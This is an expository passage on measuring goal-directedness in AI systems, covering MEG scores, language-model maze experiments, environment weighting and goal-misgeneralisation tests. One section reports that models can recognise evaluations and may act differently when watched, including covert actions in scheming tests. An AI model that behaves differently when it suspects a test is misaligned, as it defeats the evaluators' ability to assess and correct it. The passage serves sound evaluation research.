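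If the goal is collecting cheese, the best model predicts all ten of the green-door mouse's turns with certainty, so that mouse scores 10 × ln 2 = 6.93 nats. The red-door mouse turns at random, so no model predicts its turns better than chance and it scores 0. The choice of door adds nothing to either score, because a cheese-seeking mouse has no reason to prefer one row to the other.

The other scores have the same problem. Against perfect play, the green-door mouse has a GD of 1 and the red-door mouse a GD of 0. Their optimal-action agreement is 1.00 and about 0.55, respectively. Considering other goals doesn't help much, because no goal can explain more of the red-door mouse's behavior than its choice of door, which is worth 0.69 nats.

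The score of 0 correctly describes what the red-door mouse does when it is free to choose, but it would poorly predict what the mouse does if someone later puts it in the green row. An evaluator who cares about that case should choose the starting points, for example by starting each mouse in each row half the time. The two mice then behave identically and get the same score.

That score still depends on how the evaluator combines the rows. Averaging the MEG of each row gives (6.93 + 0)/2 = 3.47 nats. Pooling the runs gives 1.31 nats, because the mouse finds the cheese in 75% of the pooled runs and a single value of β has to fit both its perfect turns in the green row and its random turns in the red one. Separate scores are more informative here because they show that the mouse pursues cheese in the green row but not in the red one.

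### Difficulty can raise or lower a score

MacDermott and colleagues varied the difficulty of a task in CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid. The system starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right corner while avoiding a cliff along the top row. On 30% of moves, wind pushes it an extra square up. The researchers made the task easier by extending the goal from one square to two, three and four, and scored an optimal policy for each version.

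Known-utility MEG fell as the goal region grew, although every policy was optimal. More policies do well when the goal region is larger, so doing well is weaker evidence that a system is aiming for it. Unknown-utility MEG stayed high because the optimal policy heads for the nearest goal squares, so it also fits the narrower goal of reaching only those squares, which is harder to do by accident.

An optimal policy gets a higher known-utility MEG in a harder environment, but real systems make more mistakes as tasks get harder, which lowers their scores. Which effect is larger depends on the system and the score, so a reader who knows only that the tests were harder can't tell whether the results went up or down.

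### A language model in grid mazes

Arghal and colleagues measured how maze difficulty affects optimal-action agreement in GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight language model that OpenAI released in 2025. They gave the model each maze as a text grid with every cell visible and instructed it to reach the goal in as few steps as possible. The model chose one move at a time.

The grids measured 7, 9, 11, 13 or 15 squares on each side. Wall density took six values from 0, a fully open grid, to 1, a maze without any loops. For each of the 30 combinations, the researchers generated 10 random grids and ran the model 10 times on each, which makes 300 grids and 3,000 runs. The decline in agreement with size and density was steady:

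| Grid size | Optimal moves | Wall density | Optimal moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 97.3% | 0.0 | 100.0% |
| 9 | 95.2% | 0.2 | 94.5% |
| 11 | 84.1% | 0.4 | 88.9% |
| 13 | 79.4% | 0.6 | 87.3% |
| 15 | 78.7% | 0.8 | 84.4% |
| | | 1.0 | 66.6% |

Agreement also fell roughly linearly with distance from the goal, up to 20 steps. With grid size and density controlled for, distance had much effect only on the larger grids. The model's moves also varied more from run to run as the grids got larger and denser.

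The limit on the length of each run also affects these figures. Arghal and colleagues stopped each run after 1.5 times the length of the shortest path, to reduce the influence of runs in which the model got stuck moving back and forth. Suppose the shortest path is 20 steps, and a system makes 10 correct moves and then moves back and forth between two squares. Half of those later moves are towards the goal and count as optimal. Agreement is 20/30 = 0.67 if the run stops after 30 steps, but 55/100 = 0.55 if it stops after 100.

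The researchers also set the model's reasoning effort to "low", because at higher settings it failed to finish reasoning on large, dense grids. Part of the decline might therefore come from the low reasoning effort.

Arghal and colleagues left out mazes in which fog hid each cell until the model came within three squares of it. In these mazes, GPT-OSS-20B backtracked needlessly, walked into walls and headed for known dead ends. GPT-5.1-Thinking, a much stronger model from late 2025, also backtracked and headed for dead ends. The researchers couldn't tell whether such behavior showed a lack of ability or a lack of goal-directedness. That is a sensible reason to exclude the foggy mazes, but the scores therefore describe only mazes in which the model can see everything. Including the foggy mazes would probably have lowered the average.

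Varying a test's difficulty shows the range over which a score holds. In the table, for example, the 97% score on small grids shouldn't be extended to large ones. But the test doesn't establish why the score falls. The greater difficulty is the most likely reason, but a model that gives up when a maze looks hard could produce the same curve as one that tries and fails.

To find the cause of the errors, Arghal and colleagues trained a classifier to reconstruct, from the model's internal activations, where the model placed itself, the goal and the walls. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze were optimal in the reconstructed one. This suggests that many errors came from a mistaken picture of the maze. The figure needs to be compared with chance, though, because even a random move has a fair probability of being optimal on an inaccurate map.

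### Mazes of equal difficulty

The researchers also changed the mazes in ways that should not affect their difficulty. They reflected each grid, rotated it by 90 degrees, transposed it (turned its rows into columns), or swapped the start and the goal. All four changes preserve the grid's size, wall density and shortest path length. A system whose only aim is to reach the goal efficiently should do equally well on the original and changed mazes, whereas one that relies on a habit such as "go right" might not.

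Arghal and colleagues compared 300 pairs of original and transformed grids and found no significant difference in any of their measures. For agreement, the p-values (the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the transformation had no effect) ranged from 0.18 to 0.84. They conclude that features of the task drive the model's behaviour, not incidental properties of particular grids.

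This conclusion may be too strong because the comparison can hide a left-right bias. Suppose a model makes the optimal move 90% of the time when the goal is to the right and 70% of the time when it is to the left. Reflecting a grid lowers the model's score by 20 points if the goal was on the right and raises it by 20 points if the goal was on the left. If the original set contains both kinds of grid equally often, as a random set would on average, the changes cancel out. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which the researchers used, detects an overall shift in one direction, so it would miss this bias however large it was.

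A better check would be to compare the size of each change, ignoring its sign, with the variation between repeated runs on the same grid. In this example the typical change would be 20 points, which would be easy to see with enough runs. Evaluators could also sort the grids by the direction of the goal before comparing them.

Mazes that are equally hard for a shortest-path algorithm may also not be equally hard for a language model. In a text grid, neighbouring cells in a row are next to each other, while neighbouring cells in a column are a whole line apart. If transposing a maze changed the score, columns might simply be harder for the model to read.

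Difficulty-preserving changes therefore test whether a score depends on details unrelated to the goal. If it does, the evaluator needs to average over those details or report them. Otherwise, the evaluator can extend the score to other mazes of the same kind, but not to harder ones. Stability also doesn't show that the score is high for the right reason, because a system that moves at random would pass all four tests.

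### A key that opens nothing

Arghal and colleagues then added objects that look relevant to the goal. In one environment, the model had to fetch a key to unlock a door that blocked its way. It succeeded in all 100 runs, and 98.7% of its moves were optimal.

They then removed the door, which made the key useless. The model still reached the goal in 98.9% of runs, and 97.2% of its moves were optimal, but it picked up the key in 17% of runs. Of its non-optimal moves, 75% went towards the key. That percentage is based on few moves, and some mistakes would lead towards the key by chance.

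Another grid had two equally short routes to the goal, with a useless key on one of them. The model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. It reached the goal in 71.4% of runs, compared with 75.5% in an identical grid without the key. With 100 pairs of runs, that difference is about four successes and could easily be chance. The evidence that the model preferred the route with the key is stronger, because a model with no preference would be unlikely to take one route two-thirds of the time. Counting how often the model took the same route when there was no key on it would make this evidence stronger.

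Agreement was slightly higher with the key (76.0%) than without it (74.3%). Both routes are optimal, so choosing the one with the key does not lower agreement. An evaluator who looked only at agreement would miss the model's attraction to the key. Arghal and colleagues suggest that this attraction comes from training, where keys are often associated with progress in games. To find out whether a model has a second goal, an evaluator needs environments in which the two goals require different moves.

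### Every average has weights

When an evaluator combines results from several environments, some of the weights are set without anyone choosing them. Suppose a system makes a 5-step run with every move optimal and a 25-step run with 60% of moves optimal. Averaging over runs, as Arghal and colleagues do, gives 0.80. Averaging over steps gives 20/30 = 0.67, because the longer run counts five times as much as the shorter one.

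MEG adds up evidence over decisions, so averaging raw scores gives long tasks more weight. A row of ten chambers can contribute up to 6.93 nats, compared with 0.69 for a one-move corridor. Dividing each score by its maximum before averaging removes this imbalance. Averages of rescaled scores have other problems, though, which depend on the baseline.

Evaluators usually weight all environments equally, which gives an overall agreement of 87% in the maze experiment. Putting all the weight on open grids would give 100%, and putting it all on mazes without loops would give 67%. The equally weighted average also depends on how the evaluator divides up the possibilities, so equal weighting isn't neutral. If the researchers had added densities of 0.85, 0.9 and 0.95, the average would probably have fallen, even though the model would have been the same.

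Weights can also determine which of two systems scores higher. Suppose a specialist scores 1 in maze environments and 0 in block-building ones, while an all-rounder scores 0.6 in both. If mazes have weight w and block-building has weight 1 − w, the specialist's average is w and the all-rounder's is always 0.6. The specialist therefore scores higher only if w is greater than 0.6, and with equal weights it scores lower, at 0.5.

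For any two systems that each lead in one family, the threshold is

w = (all-rounder's lead in block-building) / (all-rounder's lead in block-building + specialist's lead in mazes)

Here the threshold is 0.6/(0.6 + 0.4) = 0.6. Reporting it is often more useful than defending an exact weight, because readers can usually say whether mazes make up more than 60% of what they care about, even if they can't give a precise figure. If one system leads in both families, no choice of weights can reverse the order.

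Evaluators can also account for how easy the goal is to reach. To compute a score called the generalisation factor, they start the system from every state from which it could reach the goal. They give each start 1 if the system reaches the goal and 0 if it doesn't, then subtract a "triviality" term that is larger when random moves would also reach the goal quickly. The generalisation factor is the average over all starts.

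Starting the system from every such state would solve the problem with the two doors, since the system could no longer avoid part of the environment. The triviality term depends on the goal and the environment but not on the system, so for a fixed goal it lowers every system's average by the same amount. For example, if the average triviality is 0.5, systems that succeed from 90% and 70% of starts score 0.4 and 0.2. The term can therefore change which goal seems to fit a system best, but not which system does best on a given goal. It also doesn't make success in a hard environment count more than success in an easy one.

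### Weighting by simplicity

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) tried to find weights that don't depend on anyone's preferences. They define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and they include every environment that a computer could simulate and whose total reward is limited. There are infinitely many of these, so they can't all have the same positive weight, because the weights would add up to infinity.

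They give simpler environments more weight. The score of a policy π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over all environments μ, V is the average total reward that the policy earns in μ, and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes μ. Each extra bit halves the weight, so an environment that takes 20 bits to describe counts about a thousandth as much as one that takes 10. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue gets a very low score, because chess is only one fairly complex environment and Deep Blue can't do anything else.

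Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight because they want to reward agents that apply Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. A simpler environment isn't necessarily easier, because an extremely complex one can still give the maximum reward whatever the agent does.

No program can calculate K for every environment, so the exact score cannot be computed. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) estimates it by generating programs one random bit at a time and testing the agent in the environments they produce. Short programs come up more often, so the sampling itself favours simple environments.

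The length of a program depends on the programming language, or reference machine, that runs it. Legg and Hutter argue that the choice of machine hardly matters, because any such machine can simulate any other with a translation program of fixed length. Changing machines therefore alters K by at most a constant, which they expect to be small for reasonable machines. But the weights depend exponentially on K, so a constant of only 10 bits can multiply or divide a weight by 1,024.

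Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show how much the weights can matter. In one of their examples, an extreme version of the two doors, the agent's first action leads either to the maximum reward forever or to no reward forever. They give this environment 99.9% of the weight and share the rest among all environments in the original proportions. Any policy then scores above 0.999 or below 0.001, depending only on its first action. Yet dividing the original weights by a thousand has the same effect as making every program about 10 bits longer, which seems like a small change.

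They also prove that for any computable policy, even doing nothing, some reference machine puts its score as close as we like to the maximum. The proof gives most of the weight to an environment that stops all rewards as soon as the agent departs from the chosen policy. AIXI, the theoretical agent that gets the top score on its own reference machine, can score close to zero on another.

These machines seem contrived, and Leike and Hutter agree that we should regard them as unnatural, but it is hard to say what makes a machine natural. We could require short translation programs to and from some standard machine, but we would still have to choose the standard machine. An earlier attempt to find a natural machine looked for a stable distribution over machines that simulate one another, but no such distribution exists.

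Evaluators also cannot avoid choosing weights by looking for a system that does at least as well as its rivals in every environment. Leike and Hutter prove that when the set contains all computable environments, no policy can do at least as well as another in every environment and better in some, because there is always an environment that rewards the second policy and punishes the first. Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, find a similar result for agents whose own code is part of the environment. For each agent, there is an environment that detects its code and gives it no reward, while rewarding every other agent.

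These results concern intelligence scores over infinite sets of environments, and an evaluator with 300 mazes doesn't face the same extremes. But the results undermine the hope that weighting environments by simplicity would make goal-directedness scores neutral. It seems better to choose weights that suit the claim the score is meant to support. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) notes that nobody would want to ride in a car driven by AIXI, because a system built with knowledge of roads would drive better, even though it would do worse in unrelated environments. If the claim is about how a system will behave in use, it is natural to weight each kind of situation by how often the system will meet it.

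### When models recognise tests

With these weights, the test environments serve as a sample of the situations that the system will meet in use, so they should be representative of those situations. This is particularly hard to ensure for language models, because they can often detect that they are being tested. If a model behaves differently in situations it classifies as tests, those situations form a separate family of environments that is common in the sample but rare in deployment.

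Let r be the share of situations that a model takes to be tests. Its average score is then

r × (score when it suspects a test) + (1 − r) × (score when it doesn't)

Suppose a model scores 0.9 when it detects signs of a test and 0.5 otherwise, and that it detects such signs in 40% of the evaluator's runs but almost never in deployment. The evaluator measures an average score of 0.66, while the average in deployment is about 0.50. Running more tests of the same kind would make the evaluator's estimate more precise, but it would stay near 0.66.

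A model that detects it is being tested may get a goal-directedness score that is too high or too low. *EvalDetectBench* (2026), a benchmark of how well models detect evaluations, points out that a model may behave well because it is being watched, or badly because it has worked out that actions in a simulation have no consequences. It might likewise put more effort into a task it expects someone to grade, or less into one where it thinks nothing real is at stake. The evidence so far comes mainly from safety evaluations, so the size of the effect on goal-directedness scores is unknown.

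There is good evidence that models can distinguish tests from deployment. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (August 2026) reports results from simple classifiers trained on the internal activations of six models. For every model, the best classifier ranked a random test prompt above a random deployment prompt more than 70% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. This shows that the models contain the information, but not that they act on it. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) cites more direct evidence from tests for scheming, in which models could take covert actions. Explicit reasoning about being in a test could reduce such actions, and removing that reasoning could increase them.

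Tests can differ greatly from real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 showed signs that it thought it was being tested roughly 100 to 1,000 times as often in traditional alignment evaluations as in production traffic. In simulated deployments, the rate was much closer to the production level. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* describes an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested too often for the results to be reliable.

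Telling a model that it is in real use doesn't fully convince it. In experiments for *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), models told this still gave a probability of 15% to 55% that they were in an evaluation. Without the instruction, the probability was about the same or higher.

Making the tests more realistic seems more promising. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) describes two ways to do this. One is to have the simulator draft several versions of each step, revise them with advice from a copy of the tested model on what would look more realistic, and use the most convincing one. The other, for coding tasks, is to run the model inside the kind of software it would use in deployment. Combining the two methods worked better than either alone and compared favourably with using the same computing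 power for more test runs. We should expect this if the problem is that the sample of tests is unrepresentative rather than small.

Evaluators can check the result by comparing how often a model mentions being tested during evaluations with how often it does so in real use. The developers of the language model Beam did this in November 2026, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives similar rates for both, except in tests that try to trick the model into ignoring its safeguards. In those tests, the model sometimes remarked on the attempt, which the developers think may be a useful habit.

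Similar rates are encouraging but not conclusive, since a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. Evaluators also can't fix a biased sample by discarding the runs in which the model mentions a test. The model would still have silently recognised the test in some of the remaining runs, and the discarded runs may differ in other ways, such as being the most artificial or difficult. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) acknowledges a related limit of its own alignment tests, which is that observing no failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

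Grid mazes are an extreme case. Arghal and colleagues begin their prompt by telling the model that it is controlling an agent in a grid, which hardly anyone would do outside an experiment. This matters little for a claim about how the model navigates mazes, but much more if someone uses the 87% to predict how persistently the same model would pursue a goal in an email account or codebase, because the sample contains no such situations.

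## Testing in environments where candidate goals conflict

An agent may score highly for one goal because it is pursuing another that leads to the same actions. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to play CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which gives the only reward. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers put it in random places, the agent usually ignored it and ran to the end of the level, because it had learned to go right rather than to get the coin.

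This is an example of goal misgeneralisation, in which a system keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them to pursue a goal other than the one its training rewarded. Langosco and colleagues contrast it with capability failure, in which the system no longer does anything sensible.

Behavioural scores from the training levels could not have revealed the problem, because "get the coin" and "go right" led to the same moves there. Not specifying a goal in advance doesn't help either. In a small grid world, Langosco and colleagues used Orseau and colleagues' method to calculate the probability that a policy was a goal-seeking agent rather than a device. The probability was 0.9999 both for a policy that always reached the goal and for one that went to where the goal used to be. Only a policy that had memorised a single route got a low probability, 0.07.

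### Why random levels are not enough

Suppose the goals of reaching the coin and going right conflict in 2% of levels. An agent that always goes right then behaves like a coin-seeking agent in the other 98%. A random sample of 50 levels has a 36% chance (0.98^50) of containing no conflict, in which case the agent would appear to seek the coin every time. An evaluator needs 149 random levels for a 95% chance of seeing even one conflict, and could easily dismiss a single failure as a mistake.

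MEG has the same weakness. If each level is a single choice between left and right, the agent that always goes right scores 0.60 nats for the coin goal, out of a possible 0.69. An agent that seeks the coin but makes a mistake in 2% of levels also scores 0.60. If the evaluator instead puts the coin on the left in half of the levels, the agent that always goes right scores 0 for the coin goal and 0.69 for going right.

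Results from levels with a conflict still need a control, because an agent that ignores the coin will sometimes run into it. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels with random coin positions, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The difference may just reflect the standard agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava, rather than any pursuit of the coin. An evaluator would need roughly 3,000 levels per agent to detect a difference of this size reliably. Langosco and colleagues used a different control, working out how often an agent that couldn't see the coin would touch it by accident.

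Moving the coin also doesn't distinguish "go right" from "go to the end wall", so Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times and went straight through every time, which is strong evidence that the wall wasn't its goal. However, the part of the network that estimates future reward gave its highest values just before the wall, so different parts of one system can fit different goals.

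In another experiment, an agent trained to reach a yellow line in a maze had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, so colour mattered more to it than shape. The test doesn't show whether the agent would prefer the gem to some other yellow object, because it was never offered both.

### Distinguishing levels

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) formally defines conflicts between a true goal and a proxy goal. A level is one layout of a task. It is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal. It is distinguishing if some policy optimal for the proxy falls short of the maximum return on the true goal by more than a chosen margin.

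This definition treats the two goals differently. Suppose the cheese lies on the only path to a corner. A mouse that wants to reach the corner gets the cheese on the way, so the level is non-distinguishing for the true goal "get the cheese". But a mouse that wants only the cheese may stop there and never reach the corner. An evaluator could therefore use the level to tell the two mice apart, even though it is useless for training a mouse to want cheese.

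A proxy-seeker can score well in training and badly in deployment if distinguishing levels become more common. Suppose their share rises from 2% to 90%, and the proxy-seeker gets a return of 0 in those levels and 1 in the rest. Its average return falls from 0.98 to 0.10, so an evaluator who treats 0.98 as a pass would accept a policy that fails in most deployment levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that training carries a similar risk. If training accepts any policy within some tolerance of the best average return, and the share of distinguishing levels is no larger than that tolerance, then training can accept a policy that pursues the proxy perfectly in deployment. The theorem shows only that such a policy exists, not that training will find it.

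They tested how large the share of distinguishing levels in training needs to be in three grid worlds. In one, the cheese was usually in the top left corner, and the proxy was to go to that corner. In another, the cheese was usually on a dish, and the proxy was to go to the dish. In the third, the agent had to collect keys to open chests, and the proxy was to collect more keys than it needed. They varied this share from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison, and then tested the agents on distinguishing levels alone.

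With ordinary training, agents in the corner and key tasks pursued the proxy until it conflicted with the intended goal in about 10% of training levels, but 1% was enough to prevent this in the dish task. Langosco and colleagues had found that placing the coin randomly in 2% of training levels greatly reduced misgeneralisation in CoinRun. The share needed therefore varies at least tenfold between tasks, so we can infer little about which goal a system learned from knowing only that its training included some conflicts.

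As a remedy, Abdel Sadek and colleagues train more on levels where the agent has high regret, which is the gap between its return and the best possible return. An agent that ignores the cheese has high regret wherever the cheese is away from the corner, so training keeps selecting these levels. They prove that if training brings the worst-case regret within some tolerance of its minimum, the agent's return on the true goal will be within the same tolerance of the best possible return, for any mix of levels in deployment.

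Real training methods only approximate this. When 1% of levels in the corner task were distinguishing, every regret-based method tested produced agents that went for the cheese. The best method, which edits levels and calculates the best possible return exactly, worked in all three tasks at every nonzero share of distinguishing levels. When the same method had to estimate the best return from the agent's own past runs, it did worse than ordinary training in the key task. High returns are rare in that task, so the method underestimated the agent's regret.

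Evaluators could use this idea to search for levels where a system falls far short of the best possible return. The search can find conflicts with a proxy that nobody has thought of, but it will also find levels that are too hard for the system.

Candidate goals can also conflict to different degrees. Abdel Sadek and colleagues moved the cheese through 122 positions in one maze and found that some agents reached it in only some of those positions. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that training with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of CoinRun levels was enough for an agent to find coins anywhere. But in Langosco and colleagues' mazes, agents kept using location as a proxy until the goal could appear in quite a large region. A test with only one conflicting layout could therefore make an agent seem more or less committed to a goal than it would across many layouts.

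### Identifying a goal from chosen environments

These tests mostly compare goals the evaluator has already thought of. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) asks whether an experimenter who chooses the environments could work out a system's reward function from scratch.

They distinguish two obstacles. Representational unidentifiability arises because some reward functions, such as a function and its double, make the same behaviour optimal in every environment. No experiment can separate these, but the difference has no effect on behaviour. They set aside constant reward functions because these are compatible with any behaviour. Experimental unidentifiability arises when two functions make the same behaviour optimal in the environments tried so far but not in all others. For example, an agent that always heads for square x might also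 value square y a little. The experimenter can test this by adding walls that put x at least 11 steps away and y at most 4. If the agent now goes to y, it values y too.

Amin and Singh prove that experiments can remove the second obstacle entirely if the experimenter can decide where every action leads. The method has two stages:

1. Find the best and worst states. The experimenter pairs up the states and lets the agent either stay where it is or move to the other state in the pair. One environment can contain many pairs, so each round halves the number of candidates, as in a knockout tournament.
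2. Find the value of every other state. The agent chooses between staying in a state and taking a gamble that leads to either the best state or the worst one for good. The experimenter adjusts the odds until the agent is indifferent, which gives the value of the state.

The number of environments needed grows only with the logarithm of d/ε, where d is the number of states and ε the permitted error. For 100 states and an error of 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, about 21 environments are enough: seven to find the best state, seven to find the worst and seven for the gambles.

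Amin and Singh also simulated an experimenter who could only add walls to a 10-by-10 grid, in which one square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. With any single maze, the largest error in the estimated rewards was above 5. After 25 mazes, this error was 0.27 if the experimenter always picked the maze that would rule out the most remaining reward functions, but 0.97 with the better of two random selection methods. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) continues this work, using several tasks to infer rewards that carry over to new ones.

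Arghal and colleagues consider the assumptions behind this result unlikely to hold for language-model agents. Some of them are closer to holding than others:

| Assumption | Does it hold for language models? |
|---|---|
| The system acts optimally in every environment | No. GPT-OSS-20B, for example, made many mistakes in the denser mazes. |
| It has one reward function that stays the same across environments | Doubtful. Instructions change what a model pursues, and so may the suspicion of a test. |
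| It understands how each new environment works | Partly. The evaluator can explain the rules in the prompt, but the model may misread them. |
| The experimenter can make actions lead anywhere | Mostly, in simulations, but strange rules may make the test obvious. |
| The experimenter sees the whole policy | Not directly, but an evaluator can put the model in each situation many times and count its choices. |
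| The experimenter can list every state that may carry reward | Only in small artificial worlds. |

The assumption that the system chooses optimally causes the most trouble. The method keeps only reward functions that fit every observation, so one mistake by the system can rule out the true reward function. Repeating each choice helps when the system clearly prefers one option. If it picks that option 80% of the time, the majority of nine tries is right 98% of the time. But the gambles work by bringing the system close to indifference, where it chooses almost at random. With language models, evaluators can therefore hope to learn which of two outcomes a system prefers, but probably not exactly how much it prefers it.

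### When the system's beliefs are unknown

An evaluator who knows a system's goal may still not be able to predict its behaviour in a new environment, because that behaviour also depends on how the system believes the environment works. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) calculate how much past behaviour narrows down future choices when these beliefs are unknown. They assume that the system maximises expected utility according to an internal model of cause and effect, and that this model correctly predicts the results of its decisions in the environment where its past behaviour was observed.

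The main example is a medical AI that chooses between treatments A and B. The evaluator wants to predict its choice for patients who also take a second drug, which fixes their blood pressure at a certain level. In the original data, 40% of patients had this level naturally. Treatment B worked for all of them and treatment A for half, so this group gives B an advantage of 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 in the overall success rate. Nobody has seen how the other 60% respond once the drug changes their blood pressure. The AI could believe that only B works for them, or that only A does. Its estimate of B's overall advantage could be anywhere from 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4 to 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8, so the evaluator can't rule out either choice.

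If more than two-thirds of the original patients had this blood pressure and the success rates were the same, the known advantage would outweigh anything the AI could believe about the rest, and the evaluator could predict that it would choose B. Bellot and colleagues also show that observing the system in several environments can narrow the range. But if the system learns only that some part of the environment has changed, and the evaluator doesn't know how it interprets the change, its past behaviour doesn't rule out any choice.

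The range also widens if the AI has learned a proxy for health. Suppose the proxy indicates health in at least 90% of cases where the patient is healthy. The lower limit on B's advantage then falls from −0.4 to −0.64. If nothing is known about how the proxy relates to health, the limit is −1, the lowest possible value.

These bounds matter for conflict tests because an unexpected choice may come from a mistaken belief rather than a rival goal. An agent that wants the coin but believes it is still on the right will go right. With enough experiments, an evaluator could in principle recover the agent's beliefs too. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) proves that, for almost all environments that meet its assumptions, the optimal policies under a sufficiently rich set of changes to the environment reveal the causal structure of everything that affects utility. This approach again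 requires optimal behaviour, and it needs far more experiments than most evaluators could run.

### Does the system adapt?

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent, roughly, as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to block a pipe perfectly isn't an agent, because it wouldn't adapt to a wider pipe.

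In one example, a mouse stands on ice between two squares. It reaches the square it chooses 75% of the time and otherwise slips to the other one. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, so trying to go right gets the mouse the cheese 70% of the time. The experimenter then lowers the probability that the cheese is on the right to 0.1 and gives the mouse enough trials to learn this. A mouse that wants the cheese switches to going left.

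The test can also distinguish ends from means. If the ice changes so that the mouse usually slips, the mouse should again reverse its choice, which shows that its position matters to it. The experimenter then makes the chance of getting cheese independent of the mouse's position. If the mouse no longer responds to changes in the ice, it cared about its position only as a way to get cheese.

A trained policy usually fails this test because it no longer learns. Kenton and colleagues therefore often count the policy and its training process together as the agent. In CoinRun, the two together adapt to the coin's position, since retraining with coins in other places produces a policy that collects them, but the finished policy alone doesn't adapt. An evaluator who wants to predict a deployed system should test the finished policy. A language model may pass without further training, since it can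 read about the change in its prompt.

MacDermott and colleagues object that the result depends on how the experimenter draws the causal model. Kenton and colleagues' algorithm needs special variables for the rules that govern the environment, and it can find an agent when the model includes these variables but none in an equivalent model without them. It also gives only a yes-or-no answer. MEG avoids both problems, but it describes behaviour only in the situations the system meets. As future work, MacDermott and colleagues suggest computing MEG on the behaviour that follows such interventions, which might separate true goals from those that correlate with them.

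Suppose an evaluator puts the coin first on the right and then on the left, and an agent goes right both times. If the evaluator computes MEG for the coin goal separately in each case, the agent scores the full 0.69 nats both times, because MEG gives the same score for always missing the coin as for always getting it. If the evaluator fits a single rationality parameter to both cases, the score is 0. The extension should therefore use a single parameter across interventions, or give a negative score for doing worse than random play.

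### How to build a conflict test

An evaluator can combine these ideas in the following procedure:

1. List the rival goals before looking at the results, since it is easy to fit a goal to behaviour after the fact. Good candidates are things that coincided with the stated goal in training, such as a location, a colour or an intermediate step.
2. For each pair of goals, work out the best actions in the existing environments and count how often they differ. If they rarely differ, build new environments instead of sampling more of the old ones.
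3. Build the new environments in matched sets that change only what separates the goals. For CoinRun, this could mean the same level with the coin at the right, in the middle and at the left. Keep the difficulty similar, and include mild conflicts as well as extreme ones.
4. Check that the system can reach each goal when no rival is present, and that it has noticed the change. A language model can be asked where the coin is, although a correct answer doesn't guarantee that it uses the information.
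5. Run a control without the object in question, as with the useless keys in the grid mazes, to see how often the system would go that way anyway.
6. Choose the number of runs from the smallest difference that would matter.
7. Report the results separately for environments with and without a conflict, so that readers can weight them by how often they expect conflicts in real use.

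## Choosing the set of candidate goals

An evaluator has to choose the candidate goals before testing whether they conflict. A very large set will contain a goal that fits almost any behaviour, but a small set may leave out the goal that the system is pursuing.

### Some goal fits every behaviour

For any deterministic policy, one can define a utility function that gives 1 when the system takes the action the policy prescribes in that situation and 0 otherwise. Only that policy is optimal for this function, so it gets the highest MEG (the gain in prediction over uniform guessing) that the environment allows. The construction works just as well for a mouse that follows a meaningless sequence of turns as for a chess champion.

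MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that, with a rich enough goal class, every deterministic policy is maximally goal-directed towards its own actions. Since a language model acts by producing text, they see little point in computing its MEG for the text it outputs.

The tailor-made function is harder to dismiss than the one that gives every outcome zero, because it predicts every action correctly. Its flaw is that someone chose it to fit behaviour they already knew, as with the lectern's supposed desire to stay where it is.

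### Larger classes give higher scores

Adding goals to a class can never lower unknown-utility MEG. Let U be a goal class and V a larger class that contains all of U. Then

MEG(π, V) = max over u in V of MEG(π, u) ≥ max over u in U of MEG(π, u) = MEG(π, U)

because every goal that competes for the second maximum also competes for the first. The score may rise because one of the new goals is the right one, or just because more goals have had a chance to fit by luck.

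A simple example shows how strong the effect of luck can be. Suppose a system makes ten left-or-right choices, each fixed in advance by a coin flip, so it has no goal. Each candidate goal also corresponds to a random sequence of ten turns. The evaluator counts how many of the system's turns agree with each goal and reports the best match.

| Candidate goals | Average agreement of the best one |
|---|---|
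| 1 | 5.0 out of 10 |
| 4 | 6.6 out of 10 |
| 32 | 8.2 out of 10 |
| All 1,024 possible patterns | 10 out of 10 |

With 32 candidate goals, the aimless policy already looks about as goal-directed as a mouse that goes towards the cheese four times in five, and with all 1,024 it looks perfectly goal-directed.

MEG gives a uniformly random policy a score of 0 whatever the goal class, but this guarantee only covers a policy that flips a new coin every time it faces a choice. The policy in the example always repeats the result of the first flip, so running it again would produce the same ten turns and make the evaluator more confident in a goal that doesn't exist.

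### Known and unknown goals in CliffWorld

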